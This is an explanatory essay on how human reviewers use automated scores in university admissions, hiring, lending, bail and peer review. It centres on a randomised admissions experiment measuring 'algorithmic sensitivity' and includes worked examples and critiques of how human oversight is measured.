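# Human Discretion and Automated Scores in Admissions, Hiring, Lending and Peer Review

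## Scores, discretion and holistic review

Universities, employers, banks and academic journals have professionals judge people or their work from a file of documents. Many of those files now include an automated score, which is a number, rank or recommendation produced by a model. A person usually makes the final decision, and institutions tend to present that as protection against the model's mistakes. How much it protects against them depends on how the professionals use the score.

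*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes admissions at one highly selective American university in the 2021–22 cycle. Alongside each applicant's essays, transcript, recommendation letters and list of activities, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10. The score was the applicant's decile by predicted chance of admission, so a 10 meant the top tenth of the pool. The model that produced it used most of what applicants had entered in the Common Application, the form that many US colleges share, including grades, courses, essays, intended major and demographic details. It did not use the recommendation letters or the school counsellor's report, which officers could read. Officers made the admission decisions themselves, but they could use a high score as a reason to open a file early or as a warning that a busy reader might overlook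 a strong applicant.

That authority is called discretion, a professional's power to decide otherwise than a score or rule suggests. An override is a decision that departs from the one the score suggests, but at this university it is hard to say which decisions those would be. Rejecting an applicant with a 10 was routine, because the university admitted only 5.4% of the 19,545 applicants whom Lee and colleagues studied. If each decile holds about a tenth of the pool, the university had to turn down nearly half of the applicants with a 10 even if it admitted nobody else.

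### What a score predicts

The researchers trained that model on the university's earlier admissions decisions, so a score of 10 meant roughly that the university had tended to admit similar people. It did not predict how the student would do. Lee and colleagues defend using past decisions by arguing that the tool was meant to direct attention within the same process, and that a forecast of college grades would have left out much of what a university wants from an entering class. They acknowledge that any unfairness in the old decisions can carry over into the score.

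A lender's score usually predicts a later outcome, such as default on the loan, and an employer can similarly train a model on how long past hires stayed. Lenders and employers can eventually check these predictions, but only for people who got the loan or the job, because they never find out whether a rejected borrower would have repaid or a rejected applicant would have stayed. Other models predict the grade that a trained person would give an essay or a manuscript under a written rubric. A model's error here is its disagreement with human graders, who also disagree with one another.

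People who call a score "wrong" may mean different things. A default score is wrong if it mispredicts whether a borrower will repay, while an admission score trained on past decisions is wrong if it mispredicts what the committee would decide. An officer who departs from such an admission score may not be correcting an error, because the university may want something different this year. In 2023, for instance, the US Supreme Court outlawed the consideration of race in admissions. A model trained on earlier decisions would keep predicting what committees did under the old law.

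### Holistic review

Holistic review means judging a whole file in context, without a fixed formula for combining its parts. The alternative, mechanical combination, uses such a formula. *New Guide Seeks to Promote Greater Legal, Public Understanding of Holistic Admission* (2019), from the National Association for College Admission Counseling (NACAC), summarises a guide by the College Board, which runs the SAT. It lists three features of holistic review: alignment with the institution's mission, a two-part inquiry about each applicant, and attention to multiple factors. These features leave a great deal undefined, and admissions officers fill in the rest differently.

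Bastedo, Bowman and colleagues (2018), in *What are We Talking About When We Talk About Holistic Review?*, asked 311 admissions officers at 174 selective US colleges what they meant by holistic review. Nearly 95% said they used it. Half of them meant reading every part of the file, 19% meant getting to know the applicant as a person beyond grades and test scores, and 29% meant judging the applicant against the opportunities that family and school had offered. In the most selective tier of colleges, 47% gave this last definition.

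The officers' definitions of holistic review affected their decisions. Bastedo and colleagues gave the same officers simulated applications, and when the files contained good information about the applicant's high school, officers who defined holistic review in terms of context were significantly more likely to admit a low-income applicant from an underserved school. Two officers can therefore follow the same policy but use their discretion for different ends. *Admissions Officers as Street-Level Bureaucrats* (2025), which draws on 51 interviews, describes officers who use their discretion to pursue competing ideas of equity. It also reports that selective institutions around the world are increasingly adopting holistic practices.

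Early American colleges admitted students almost entirely on academic criteria. In the decades before the Second World War, as Bastedo and colleagues recount, Harvard, Yale and Princeton grew troubled by the number of Jewish students with strong academic records. They added requirements about character, personality and leadership that let admissions staff favour affluent white Protestant men. Discretion later gained a very different justification. In *Bakke* (1978) and *Grutter* (2003), the Supreme Court looked favourably on individualised review as a way to consider race, which gave public universities a strong reason to move away from formulas.

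Colleges still use holistic review after the end of the race-conscious admissions that the Court once tied it to. Bloem, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions*, report a College Board survey of July 2025 in which 88% of responding colleges used it for at least some applicants. In the same survey, 38% used an institutional formula for some applicants, and 35% guaranteed admission to some who met criteria set by a state or university system. These figures were 14% and 3% at highly selective colleges, and 67% and 65% at larger public ones. When a college reviews only some applicants holistically, grade average or class rank most often influences which ones.

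Selective colleges have drawn similar lines. AACRAO's *In Admission Decisions, the Deciders' Own Backgrounds Play a Big Role* (2016), a news item from the association of US registrars and admissions officers, describes an experiment with more than 300 admissions officers. A large share of their institutions gave holistic consideration only to midrange applicants and used academic cut-offs to admit those at the top or reject those at the bottom. The item is ten years old, so it is now useful mainly as a reminder that a college can sincerely say it practises holistic review even though many of its applicants never get one.

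The case for discretion relies on soft information, which is relevant knowledge that is hard to record as data, such as an impression from a conversation. Bloem and colleagues found that the share of colleges that accept no interviews rose from 38% to 50% in a single year, and the share that called recommendation letters at least somewhat important fell by ten percentage points. Somewhat different sets of colleges answered in the two years, so the exact size of the change is uncertain. But if the direction is right, admissions officers are losing some information that a model cannot easily use.

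Other fields rely on holistic judgement to different degrees, largely because outcomes are easier to check in some than in others. Consumer lending comes closest to mechanical combination because lenders care chiefly about repayment, which they can observe. Loan officers have more discretion with small firms and borderline cases, where the accounts provide only some of the relevant information. Recruiters generally read CVs and conduct interviews without a formula, but employers can at least see how the people they hired turned out. Peer review is more like admissions. Referees read the whole manuscript, an editor weighs their opinions, and no later event shows conclusively whether the journal should have accepted the paper.

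Admissions decisions would be hard to evaluate even with complete data. A university is building a class that has to satisfy several competing goals, so an applicant may be the right choice under one reasonable weighting of those goals and the wrong choice under another. Lee and colleagues describe such decisions as contested judgements that cannot be scored as objectively correct. This rules out the obvious test of human oversight, counting how often the officer was right when the score was wrong.

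### How a score reaches the reader

The mildest arrangement gives reviewers the score as one more piece of information alongside the file. *After mass AI college-cheating freakout* (Gecker, 2025) reports, for example, that at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, AI programs supply "data points" about each applicant's essay and transcript, and trained staff evaluate the application.

A score can also come as a recommendation. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a vendor whose models assess job applications and label each one "recommend" or "do not recommend" for the employer. An employer given a decile would still have to work out what follows from it, but can only agree or disagree with a label, which makes an override easy to identify.

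Elsewhere, the model serves as a second reader. At Virginia Tech, for example, a model and a person have each scored applicants' short essays since autumn 2025, and another person steps in if the two scores are far apart.

The last arrangement is the pre-screen, in which a score removes or ranks cases before a person reads them. The hiring labels become a pre-screen when an employer's recruiters open only the recommended applications, because the recruiters then cannot use their discretion on the rest. Stanford HAI assumes in its calculations that a recommendation moves an application to the next stage.

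These arrangements overlap in practice. The university that Lee and colleagues studied displayed its deciles beside the file, but it also let officers use them to choose which applications to read first. This is a weak form of pre-screening, and a person still read every application.

### How common the tools are

Good figures on the use of AI in admissions are scarce. Gecker quotes the chair of NACAC's admission practices committee, who says that its prevalence is difficult to gauge because the trend is so new. The best available survey of American colleges, by Bloem and colleagues, found that for the 2024–25 cycle, 5% used AI to sort and process applicants and materials for review, 3% to analyse written materials and 1% to score them automatically. A third used AI chatbots, so any headline count of colleges "using AI in admissions" is likely to include many that use it for chatbots.

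Those low numbers could be misleading because about 345 of the roughly 2,800 institutions surveyed responded, and because the question asked about "Artificial Intelligence", which an admissions dean might not take to include an older statistical ranking. The figures also predate Virginia Tech's launch. A further 16% of colleges said they were considering automated scoring of written materials and 19% AI analysis of them, so the next survey's results may differ.

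In graduate admissions, Gooch and Haviland's *The Algorithm at the Gate* (2026) surveyed members of a professional association in February 2025. About 31% of respondents never used AI in their role and about 32% used it at least weekly. Only 125 people answered that question, all of them self-selected, and "use" could mean drafting an email, so these figures are weak evidence about scoring.

The use of automated scores by employers is harder still to measure. Stanford HAI states that 90% of US employers use AI tools to sort and rank job seekers, but gives no source for the figure. Official statistics suggest a much lower share in Europe. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports Eurostat's finding that 20% of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI of any kind in 2025. The share that use it for hiring cannot be higher than that unless some firms buy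 screening software without recognising it as AI, which is possible. If the largest employers are the most likely to use such tools, the share of firms understates the share of applicants who encounter them.

### The buffering claim and Green's objection

Institutions that adopt these tools nearly always say that humans still evaluate applicants. North Carolina's admissions website says that every application "is evaluated comprehensively by extensively trained human application evaluators", and Virginia Tech says that its model only confirms the scores of human readers. Admissions staff seem to agree that humans should stay involved. Gooch and Haviland asked graduate admissions staff to rate possible uses of AI from 1 (clearly unethical) to 4 (clearly ethical), and using it to judge an applicant's overall quality with no further human evaluation received an average rating of 1.54.

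The assurance rests on a causal claim that the people who decide weaken a score's effect on final decisions. This weakening is called buffering. On this view, a score may be inaccurate, but an unlucky one will not do an applicant much harm because the person deciding has read everything else and can set it aside. A written policy can establish that officers are free to depart from a score, but not that they do so, or that they do so when the score is bad. The next section sets out a formal measure of whether they depart from scores.

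The claim is also somewhat at odds with the reasons for buying the tool. If readers ignored the score completely, buffering would be perfect, but the score would be useless to them as evidence. An institution can avoid this problem by saying that the score saves time or sets the reading order and was never meant to influence decisions. An institution that says the score improves decisions has to explain how readers can use its good information and reject its errors when both are combined in one number.

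Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that relying on human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded from the available evidence that people mostly cannot provide the oversight expected of them. He argues that the policies then create a "false sense of security" because an agency can justify a flawed or controversial algorithm by citing human oversight, without fixing the flaws. When a decision goes badly, blame falls on the front-line worker who made it rather than on the agency or the vendor. Green thinks workload partly explains why people fail at oversight. In *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, Hindi (2025) quotes him as saying that overseers often have many cases to review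 on a tight schedule.

The objection has two parts. Whether people can do the job is an empirical question, and the answer could vary a good deal between a caseworker with a queue and an admissions officer with a thick file, so a survey of government policies cannot settle it for universities or banks. The worry about legitimacy is harder to answer with evidence, because even reviewers who protect applicants from the model's errors leave the model unchanged, and their good work may become the argument for keeping it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that steady decisions in their experiment would not show that the underlying model was appropriate to use. A defender can answer that an error does an applicant little harm if reviewers keep it from affecting the decision. That seems fair, but it assumes that reviewers do this, which still has to be shown.

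Green's alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the plan, and the agency could deploy the tool only after approval.

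## What it means for a reviewer to buffer a score

To produce the evidence that Green asks for, an agency would need something to measure. The obvious candidate is how often reviewers agree with the score, but it turns out to be a poor guide to how much the score influences them. Lee and colleagues proposed a better measure, algorithmic sensitivity (AS), which is the average change in decisions about the same people when reviewers see a more favourable score instead of a less favourable one:

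AS = E[Y(higher score shown) − Y(lower score shown)]

Y is the decision about one applicant, 1 for admission and 0 for rejection. Y(higher score shown) is the decision the applicant would get if the reviewer saw the higher score, and Y(lower score shown) is the decision on the same file if the reviewer saw the lower one. E is the average over the applicants in question. If reviewers would admit 40% of a group when they saw the higher scores and 30% of the same group when they saw the lower ones, AS would be 0.10, or ten percentage points. A negative AS would mean that reviewers react against the score.

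Nobody can observe both decisions for the same applicant, because the university decides only once, with one score shown. Researchers therefore choose at random which score to show. The two groups of applicants are then alike on average, so any difference in their admission rates beyond chance must come from which score was shown.

The formula for AS does not use a correct decision as a benchmark, so AS can be applied to contested judgements such as admissions, but it cannot measure whether the reviewers decided well.

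### Pass-through

Whether an AS of two percentage points is large depends on how much the choice of score could change decisions. For example, if one model gives an applicant a 6, another gives a 7, and the university would take only applicants with a 10, a fully automatic process would reject the applicant either way. Pass-through accounts for this by dividing AS by the change that would occur if the score alone decided.

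Suppose 1,000 applicants each have two different scores, and for 200 of them only the higher score clears an automatic cut-off. If the score alone decided admission, showing the higher scores instead of the lower ones would raise the admission rate by 20 percentage points. If the reviewers' AS is 5 points, pass-through is 5/20, or 25%, and the reviewers have buffered the other 75% of the effect. Pass-through depends on the automatic rule used for comparison, so a cut-off of 8 may give a different figure from a cut-off of 10. If no applicant's two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, the denominator is zero and pass-through is undefined.

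Psychologists have older measures of the same kind. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two of them: switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer to the AI's, and weight of advice, which is how far they shift a numerical answer towards the AI's. Both require a recorded first answer, so neither can be calculated for an admissions officer who sees the score as soon as they open a file. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, notes the same difficulty for any study that shows the advice from the start.

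*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a control group that sees no AI advice to make up for the missing first answer. For each case, the potential for change is the share of the control group that disagrees with the AI, and the actual change is the difference between the two groups' average decisions. Dividing the actual change by the potential for change gives something close to pass-through, although it compares advice with no advice rather than a higher score with a lower one. The calculation also counts any movement away from the advice as zero, so it cannot show when people react against it.

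### Agreement without influence

The agreement rate is the share of decisions that match the model's recommendation, and the override rate is the share that don't. Institutions can calculate both from their records without running an experiment, which makes them appealing as evidence of oversight. However, a match doesn't show that the reviewer followed the model, because the two often reach the same conclusion independently from the same facts. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance only over cases where the person's own prior recommendation differs from the AI's, because in other cases nobody can tell whether the person followed the AI.

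A reviewer's agreement with a score can greatly overstate the score's influence, as a randomised trial in the bail court of Dane County, Wisconsin, shows. A risk tool recommended either cash bail or a "signature bond", which is release on a signed promise to return to court. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that court staff ran the tool on every case but gave the judge the result only when the case number ended in an even digit. According to counts from an updated version of the data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where the judge had seen it and 69.9% of the cases where the judge had not.

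The tool is a fixed formula and the trial began in 2017, but the same problem arises with any recommendation. The counts from Ben-Michael and colleagues also give the share of arrestees who got cash bail:

| Tool's recommendation | Cash bail, judge had not seen it | Cash bail, judge had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

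The right-hand column alone exaggerates the tool's influence. It shows that the judge imposed cash bail 40 points more often when the tool recommended it. In cases where the judge had not seen the recommendation, the gap was still 28 points. Showing the recommendation therefore accounts for at most about 12 points, and some of that may be due to the summary of criminal history that staff handed over with it.

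The bottom row would mislead in the other direction. The overall rate of cash bail hardly changed, because the recommendations moved some decisions toward cash bail and others away from it.

AS cannot be calculated from the trial, which varied whether the judge saw a recommendation but not what it recommended. But a rough version of the calculation in *Beyond AI advice* is possible. The judge's decisions differed from 30.1% of the unseen recommendations and 24.5% of the seen ones, so showing the recommendations reduced disagreement by a little under a fifth.

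Accuracy and fairness are again separate questions. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge's decisions moved towards the recommendations without becoming more accurate. In an earlier analysis of preliminary data, Imai and colleagues found that the tool had little overall effect on decisions, but they also found suggestive evidence that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high risk scores. If that is right, the tool widened an existing gender gap.

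*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports a stranger example of decisions correlating with scores that did not influence them. Child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding which calls to investigate. For a time, a technical glitch made some of the displayed scores wrong. The researchers later recalculated the scores and found that the workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. The workers had not seen the correct scores, but they could look up the families' records themselves, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think this was a key reason for the match.

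Statisticians call this problem confounding. The causal diagram in *Triage Score* (2026) allows for it with an unobserved factor that affects both the recommendation and the decision. In admissions, a strong essay could be such a factor, because it can both raise the model's score and impress the officer.

Lee and colleagues seem to get this point wrong themselves when they conclude that the scores were consequential inputs to the decisions because admission rates at their university rose steadily with the displayed score. The model predicted admission from much of the same file that the officers read, so the rates would have risen with the score even if no officer had seen it. Their randomised comparison, which put AS near zero, is much better evidence of how much the scores influenced decisions.

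### The same weight, different effects

A score can also change outcomes by different amounts in two places where reviewers give it the same weight. Suppose a reader admits an applicant when w·s + h exceeds a cut-off, where s is the score, w is the weight the reader gives it, and h is the reader's own view of the applicant. Suppose also that h follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, whatever the score. Let w be 0.2, so that one extra unit of score counts as much as a fifth of a standard deviation in the reader's own view.

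A selective university might set its cut-off at 1.645. An applicant with a score of 0 then needs an h above 1.645, which has a 5.0% chance of happening. A score of 1 adds 0.2, so the required h falls to 1.445 and the chance of admission rises to 7.4%. At a lenient university with a cut-off of 0, the same change in score lowers the required h from 0 to −0.2 and raises the chance of admission from 50% to 57.9%.

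The effect is therefore 2.4 percentage points where the cutoff is 1.645 and 7.9 where it is 0, although the two readers treat the score identically. An extra 0.2 changes the outcome only for applicants who would otherwise have fallen just short, and a bell curve has far fewer people near 1.645 than near 0.

The order reverses in relative terms, because the chance of admission grows by almost half at the selective university and by about a sixth at the lenient one. Pass-through does not remove the difference. If an automatic rule would admit an applicant with a score of 1 and reject the same applicant with a score of 0, the score alone would change the chance of admission by 100 percentage points at both universities, so pass-through is 2.4% at the selective university and 7.9% at the lenient one.

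An analyst can recover the weight by converting each admission rate back into the h it implies, because the required h falls by 0.2 in both cases. But this works only if h has the assumed shape, and nobody observes h. Comparing AS between institutions that accept similar shares of applicants is safer than comparing a university that admits one in twenty with a lender that approves half.

In the same setup, admission can be strongly correlated with the score even when the score has no influence. Suppose w is zero, so the reader ignores the score, but h has a correlation of 0.5 with it because the model and the reader use some of the same facts. With the cut-off at 1.645, the reader admits 9.3% of applicants who score one standard deviation above average and 0.7% of those who score one standard deviation below. The higher-scoring applicants get in about fourteen times as often, even though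 AS is exactly zero.

### Four readers with an AS near zero

Several kinds of reviewer would produce an AS near zero, not only the careful professional who weighs the score and sets it aside.

The simplest way to buffer a score is to ignore it, which may be stubbornness or good sense. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, measure the value of an AI's signal by how much it could improve a decision beyond what the person already knows. If a score mostly repeats a transcript the reader has just studied, it adds little, however accurate it is. A reader who treats such a score as independent evidence counts the grades twice, a mistake the paper calls correlation neglect. In their model, when the overlap is large enough, a person who makes this mistake never decides better with the AI's help than without it.

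Another reader discounts small differences, treating a 6 and a 7 as the same but not a 2 and a 9. In an experiment where most applicants' two scores are close together, AS will be near zero, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish this reader from one who ignores the score. The distinction could matter a lot to an applicant. If a data error turns a 9 into a 2, it may well mislead the reader who discounts only small differences, but it will not mislead one who ignores scores. Researchers can look for readers who discount only small differences by estimating AS separately for applicants whose two scores are far apart, if there are enough of them.

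A third reader decides every file by tossing a coin. AS and pass-through are both zero, so the definition counts this as perfect buffering, but no applicant would regard it as protection. AS measures whether the score affects decisions, not whether those decisions have a sensible basis. An institution could detect the coin-tossing by giving the reader the same file twice, or by checking whether the decisions are related to the rest of the file.

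In the last case, some readers in a group follow the score while others resist it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, sort these responses by what a hiring manager would decide after seeing "hire", "do not hire" or no recommendation. A manager who complies follows the recommendation, one who ignores it makes the same choice regardless, and one who defies it does the opposite. A manager may respond differently to different applicants, so the types describe decisions rather than fixed personalities.

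With a yes-or-no recommendation, switching from "do not hire" to "hire" adds one hire where the manager complies, removes one where the manager defies it, and changes nothing where the manager ignores it. AS is therefore the share of applicants for whom managers comply minus the share for whom they defy. If each share is 10%, AS is zero, even though the outcome depends on the recommendation for one applicant in five.

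McLaughlin and Spiess assume that nobody defies, because defiance makes little sense unless the tool is badly designed or the manager has adversarial incentives. That seems reasonable for most tools, though perhaps less so in an office where some staff resent the software. Estimating AS separately for each reader would reveal a split between readers who consistently follow the score and those who consistently resist it. It would not help if the same reader followed the score on some files and resisted it on others, because the two responses would still cancel out.

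Their framework includes another type of manager, who makes one choice without a recommendation and the opposite choice with one, regardless of what is recommended. This behaviour also adds nothing to AS. For example, if seeing a score made reviewers read faster or reject more people, AS would stay at zero as long as high and low scores had the same effect.

AS also doesn't automatically carry over from one tool to another. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a manager's response depends on the whole pattern of recommendations, and that "hire" means little if the system recommends hiring everybody. If a university replaced its admissions model with one that gave far more 10s, it would have to measure AS again. Limited places cause a related difficulty, because AS concerns a change in one applicant's score while everyone else's stays the same. If every score rose by a point, the university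 would still have the same number of places to fill.

### When the reader shares the model's bias

A reader can resist a score completely and still treat applicants as unfairly as the model would. Suppose that past committees marked down applicants from one group by 0.3 compared with equally qualified applicants from elsewhere, and that the reader with the cut-off of 1.645 has absorbed the same habit. A model trained on those committees' decisions scores applicants from that group half a unit lower.

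If the reader ignores the score, an applicant from the favoured group has a 5.0% chance of admission and an equally qualified applicant from the other group has a 2.6% chance. AS is then zero, and displaying the score does no harm. If the reader gives the score a weight of 0.2, the second applicant's chance drops to 2.0%. Getting readers to ignore the score would recover those 0.6 percentage points, but the other 2.4 points of the gap would remain because they come from the reader's own judgement.

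Something close to this happened at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, where a member of staff wrote a computer program to select applicants for interview (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988, *A blot on the profession*). He studied how the school's selection panel made its choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with the panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection. It inferred race from surnames and places of birth, and it gave women and people from racial minorities a lower chance of an interview regardless of their academic record. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

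The Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of discrimination. According to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *St. George's Medical School*, the school accepted the allegations and revised its admissions procedures. But *A Blot on the Profession* stresses that the program only reproduced the bias already in the system and did not introduce a new one. If the school had kept its panel and merely shown it the program's scores, the panel could have ignored every score and still turned away much the same people.

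The school's overall figures would not have revealed the problem either. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at another London medical school, and nobody could interpret those percentages without knowing who had applied.

Experiments like the one by Lee and colleagues are especially unlikely to detect a bias of this kind. They compared two models trained on the same university's past decisions, and AS depends only on the differences between the two scores. If both models rate an applicant three deciles too low for the same historical reason, the error is present whichever score the officer sees. The comparison would look the same whether the officer followed the scores closely on this point or ignored them and shared the bias.

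## The admissions experiment that measured buffering

Universities rarely let researchers experiment on admissions officers while real places are at stake. Lee and colleagues ran such an experiment in the university's Regular Decision round, the main round of the 2021–22 cycle, with 19,545 applications. The admissions office had already decided it needed a new score, because its old tool relied heavily on SAT and ACT results and became ineffective once applicants could leave them out. The office's leaders also wanted to know how much scores would sway their staff.

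In *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support*, an overlapping team at Cornell (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) describes the workload that motivates such tools. A selective college typically has about three months to review tens of thousands of applications, so it has to decide which to read first.

### Two models that disagree about the same people

The researchers built two models using gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Both models used the same facts about each applicant. They trained Model 1 on applicants from 2020–21 and Model 2 on applicants from both 2019–20 and 2020–21.

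A standard measure of such a model is how often it ranks a randomly chosen admitted applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing would be right half the time. On 2020–21 applicants held out of the training data, Model 1 was right 86.9% of the time and Model 2 87.8%. On the early applicants of 2021–22, the figures were 80.9% and 82.0%.

The two models nevertheless put 73.2% of applicants in different deciles. Across all applicants, the average gap was 1.49 deciles, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.75. This is called predictive multiplicity: equally accurate models can give the same person different scores, because accuracy measures how often a model is wrong, not whom it is wrong about. For example, two models that each make correct yes-or-no predictions for 90 out of 100 people can disagree about as many as 20 of them, if they are wrong about different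 people.

The figure of 73.2% somewhat overstates the disagreement. The university admitted about one applicant in twenty, so most people in the middle of the pool probably had low and similar predicted chances. A rise from 2% to 3%, say, might move someone up a decile or two. As this would suggest, the models disagreed most in the middle of the range and least at the ends. But nearly one applicant in ten had two scores at least four deciles apart.

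If the score alone decided admission, some applicants would get in or not depending on whether the university had included an extra year of old data, and nobody could give a rejected applicant a good reason for that. Research on predictive multiplicity has mostly studied the models, rather than whether this arbitrariness persists when people make the decisions. Human involvement may not reduce it. Lee and colleagues cite work by Du, Ngo and Wu (2025) in which two models agree on almost every individual prediction but still lead the people who use them to act quite differently.

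### Why the university could randomise the scores

Lee and colleagues chose at random between two models' scores that the university could have defended equally well. Model 2 had done slightly better on past data, but its older training data might have made it more out of date for the coming year. This design let them test the effect of a score without deliberately harming an applicant, for example by changing a 7 to a 3.

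For each application, officers saw a decile score from one of two models, chosen by the equivalent of a coin toss. They saw Model 1's score on 9,765 applications and Model 2's on 9,780, without knowing which model it came from. When the two scores differed, the coin toss also determined whether officers saw the higher or lower one. Estimating algorithmic sensitivity (AS) requires comparing these two cases.

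The ethical case rests on what the researchers knew beforehand, so it would have been just as strong if the scores had turned out to matter. Lee and colleagues still accept that applicants whose less favourable score was shown "bore a real consequence of the design". This is fair, but using one model for everyone would have left about as many applicants with their lower score, because each model gave the higher score in almost exactly half of the disagreements.

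### The result

Lee and colleagues estimated the effect separately for applicants whom Model 1 favoured and those whom Model 2 favoured, then took a weighted average. The admission rates in the last row below use the same weights.

| Model with the higher score | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Difference in points (standard error) |
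|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | +0.29 (0.48) |
| Model 2 | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | +0.56 (0.46) |
| Either | 14,305 | 4.4% | 4.0% | +0.42 (0.33) |

The estimated AS is therefore 0.42 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.21. If the displayed score had no effect, about one experiment in five would produce a difference at least this large by chance.

The other 5,240 applicants got the same decile from both models, so the coin toss could not have changed what officers saw. Their admission rates should have been similar in the two groups, and the difference was well within chance (0.34 points, with a standard error of 0.79).

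The result is not statistically significant, but a real effect is still possible, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.07 percentage points. Lee and colleagues say this rules out effects larger than roughly one percentage point in either direction. That is right for the upper end and cautious for the lower, where the interval excludes decreases of more than about 0.2 points.

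One percentage point matters here because only 4.0% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score. An effect at the top of the interval would raise that to about 5%, so a lucky score would improve an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. The best estimate is an improvement of about a tenth. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, the researchers would need about five times as many applicants, or five admissions cycles of this size.

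The officers look better when judged by pass-through, which compares AS with the effect the score would have by itself. Suppose a computer admitted everyone with a 9 or a 10. The counts in the paper imply that between 1,882 and 3,561 of the 14,305 applicants would be admitted with their higher score but not their lower one, an automatic effect of 13 to 25 percentage points. The measured effect of 0.42 points is 2% or 3% of that, and the top of its confidence interval is at most 8%.

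That rule would admit about a fifth of the pool, far more than the university had room for. A stricter cut-off would probably change fewer outcomes, so pass-through would be higher. Even so, the officers seem to have absorbed most of the effect that an automatic rule would have passed on to applicants. The remaining effect could still matter to an applicant whose initial chance of admission was only 4%.

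### Larger gaps between the scores

If officers followed the scores, the effect should grow with the gap between the scores, because seeing an 8 instead of a 3 should matter more than seeing an 8 instead of a 7. Lee and colleagues checked this by breaking down their result by gap size, but the table in the posted version of their paper appears to contain a sign error.

When Model 1's score was three deciles higher than Model 2's, the university admitted 5.31% of applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 1.57% of those whose officers saw the lower one. AS is the first rate minus the second, so the effect should be +3.74 points, but the table has −3.74. The sign is also reversed in every other row where Model 1 gave the higher score. The total beneath those rows is correctly positive, but the printed rows average to a negative number. Reversing their signs removes the contradiction.

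The figures below are differences recalculated from the paper's admission rates. The last column combines the paper's standard errors. All effects are in percentage points.

| Gap in deciles | Applicants | Effect where Model 1 was higher | Effect where Model 2 was higher | Combined effect (approximate standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.5 (0.5) |
| 2 | 3,880 | +1.1 | +1.4 | +1.3 (0.7) |
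| 3 | 2,213 | +3.7 | +1.0 | +2.4 (0.7) |
| 4 | 1,156 | −2.8 | +3.7 | +0.4 (1.1) |
| 5 | 462 | −3.8 | −4.7 | −4.3 (1.5) |
| 6 | 164 | +2.4 | 0.0 | +1.2 (2.1) |

Lee and colleagues' main conclusion still holds after the correction, because the effect still does not rise steadily with the gap. However, the corrected figures support it a little less well than the printed ones. As printed, the two models' results for a three-decile gap have opposite signs and partly cancel out. Once corrected, both favour the higher score, and the combined effect is more than three times its standard error. Chance would seldom produce a result that strong, even allowing for the six gaps examined.

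The result for a five-decile gap is nearly as strong in the other direction, but it rests on very few admitted applicants. The percentages correspond to 1 admission among the 230 applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 11 among the 232 whose officers saw the lower one.

The estimated effect at five deciles is clearly below zero, which does not fit the explanation that officers trust a score that is moderately off but distrust one that clashes badly with the file. If officers discarded implausible scores, the effect at five deciles should be zero. A second year of data would help more than further speculation about the pattern.

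### Strong applicants and particular groups

Most disagreements involved applicants with little chance of admission, so officers might have had few opportunities to act on a lucky score. Lee and colleagues therefore looked separately at 3,561 applicants who had a 9 or 10 from at least one model and a different score from the other. They report an average effect of −0.5 percentage points, but the admission rates in their table give about +0.5, so the reported sign again seems to be wrong.

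The corrected estimate is still close to zero, with a standard error of about one point. Lee and colleagues argue that sensitivity should be easiest to detect among these applicants, but the estimate is less precise than the main one. The data are consistent with an effect of more than two points, in a group where about 9% were admitted when officers saw the lower score. Relative to the admission rate, the largest effect consistent with the data is about the same for strong applicants as for the whole pool.

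The two models gave nearly identical average scores overall, but Model 2 scored applicants from underrepresented minorities 0.48 deciles higher on average than Model 1 did, and first-generation students 0.51 deciles higher. The university could have shifted these groups' average scores just by choosing how many years of data to use.

Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on admission in any group they examined. For underrepresented minorities, the estimate was +1.6 points with a standard error of 1.2, so the confidence interval extends to about 4 points. This estimate is too imprecise to show that officers protected these applicants from an unlucky score.

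### Why the officers did not follow the score

The result could mean that officers gave the score little weight or that they disregarded only small differences. Lee and colleagues cannot tell which, because 72% of the disagreements were of one or two deciles.

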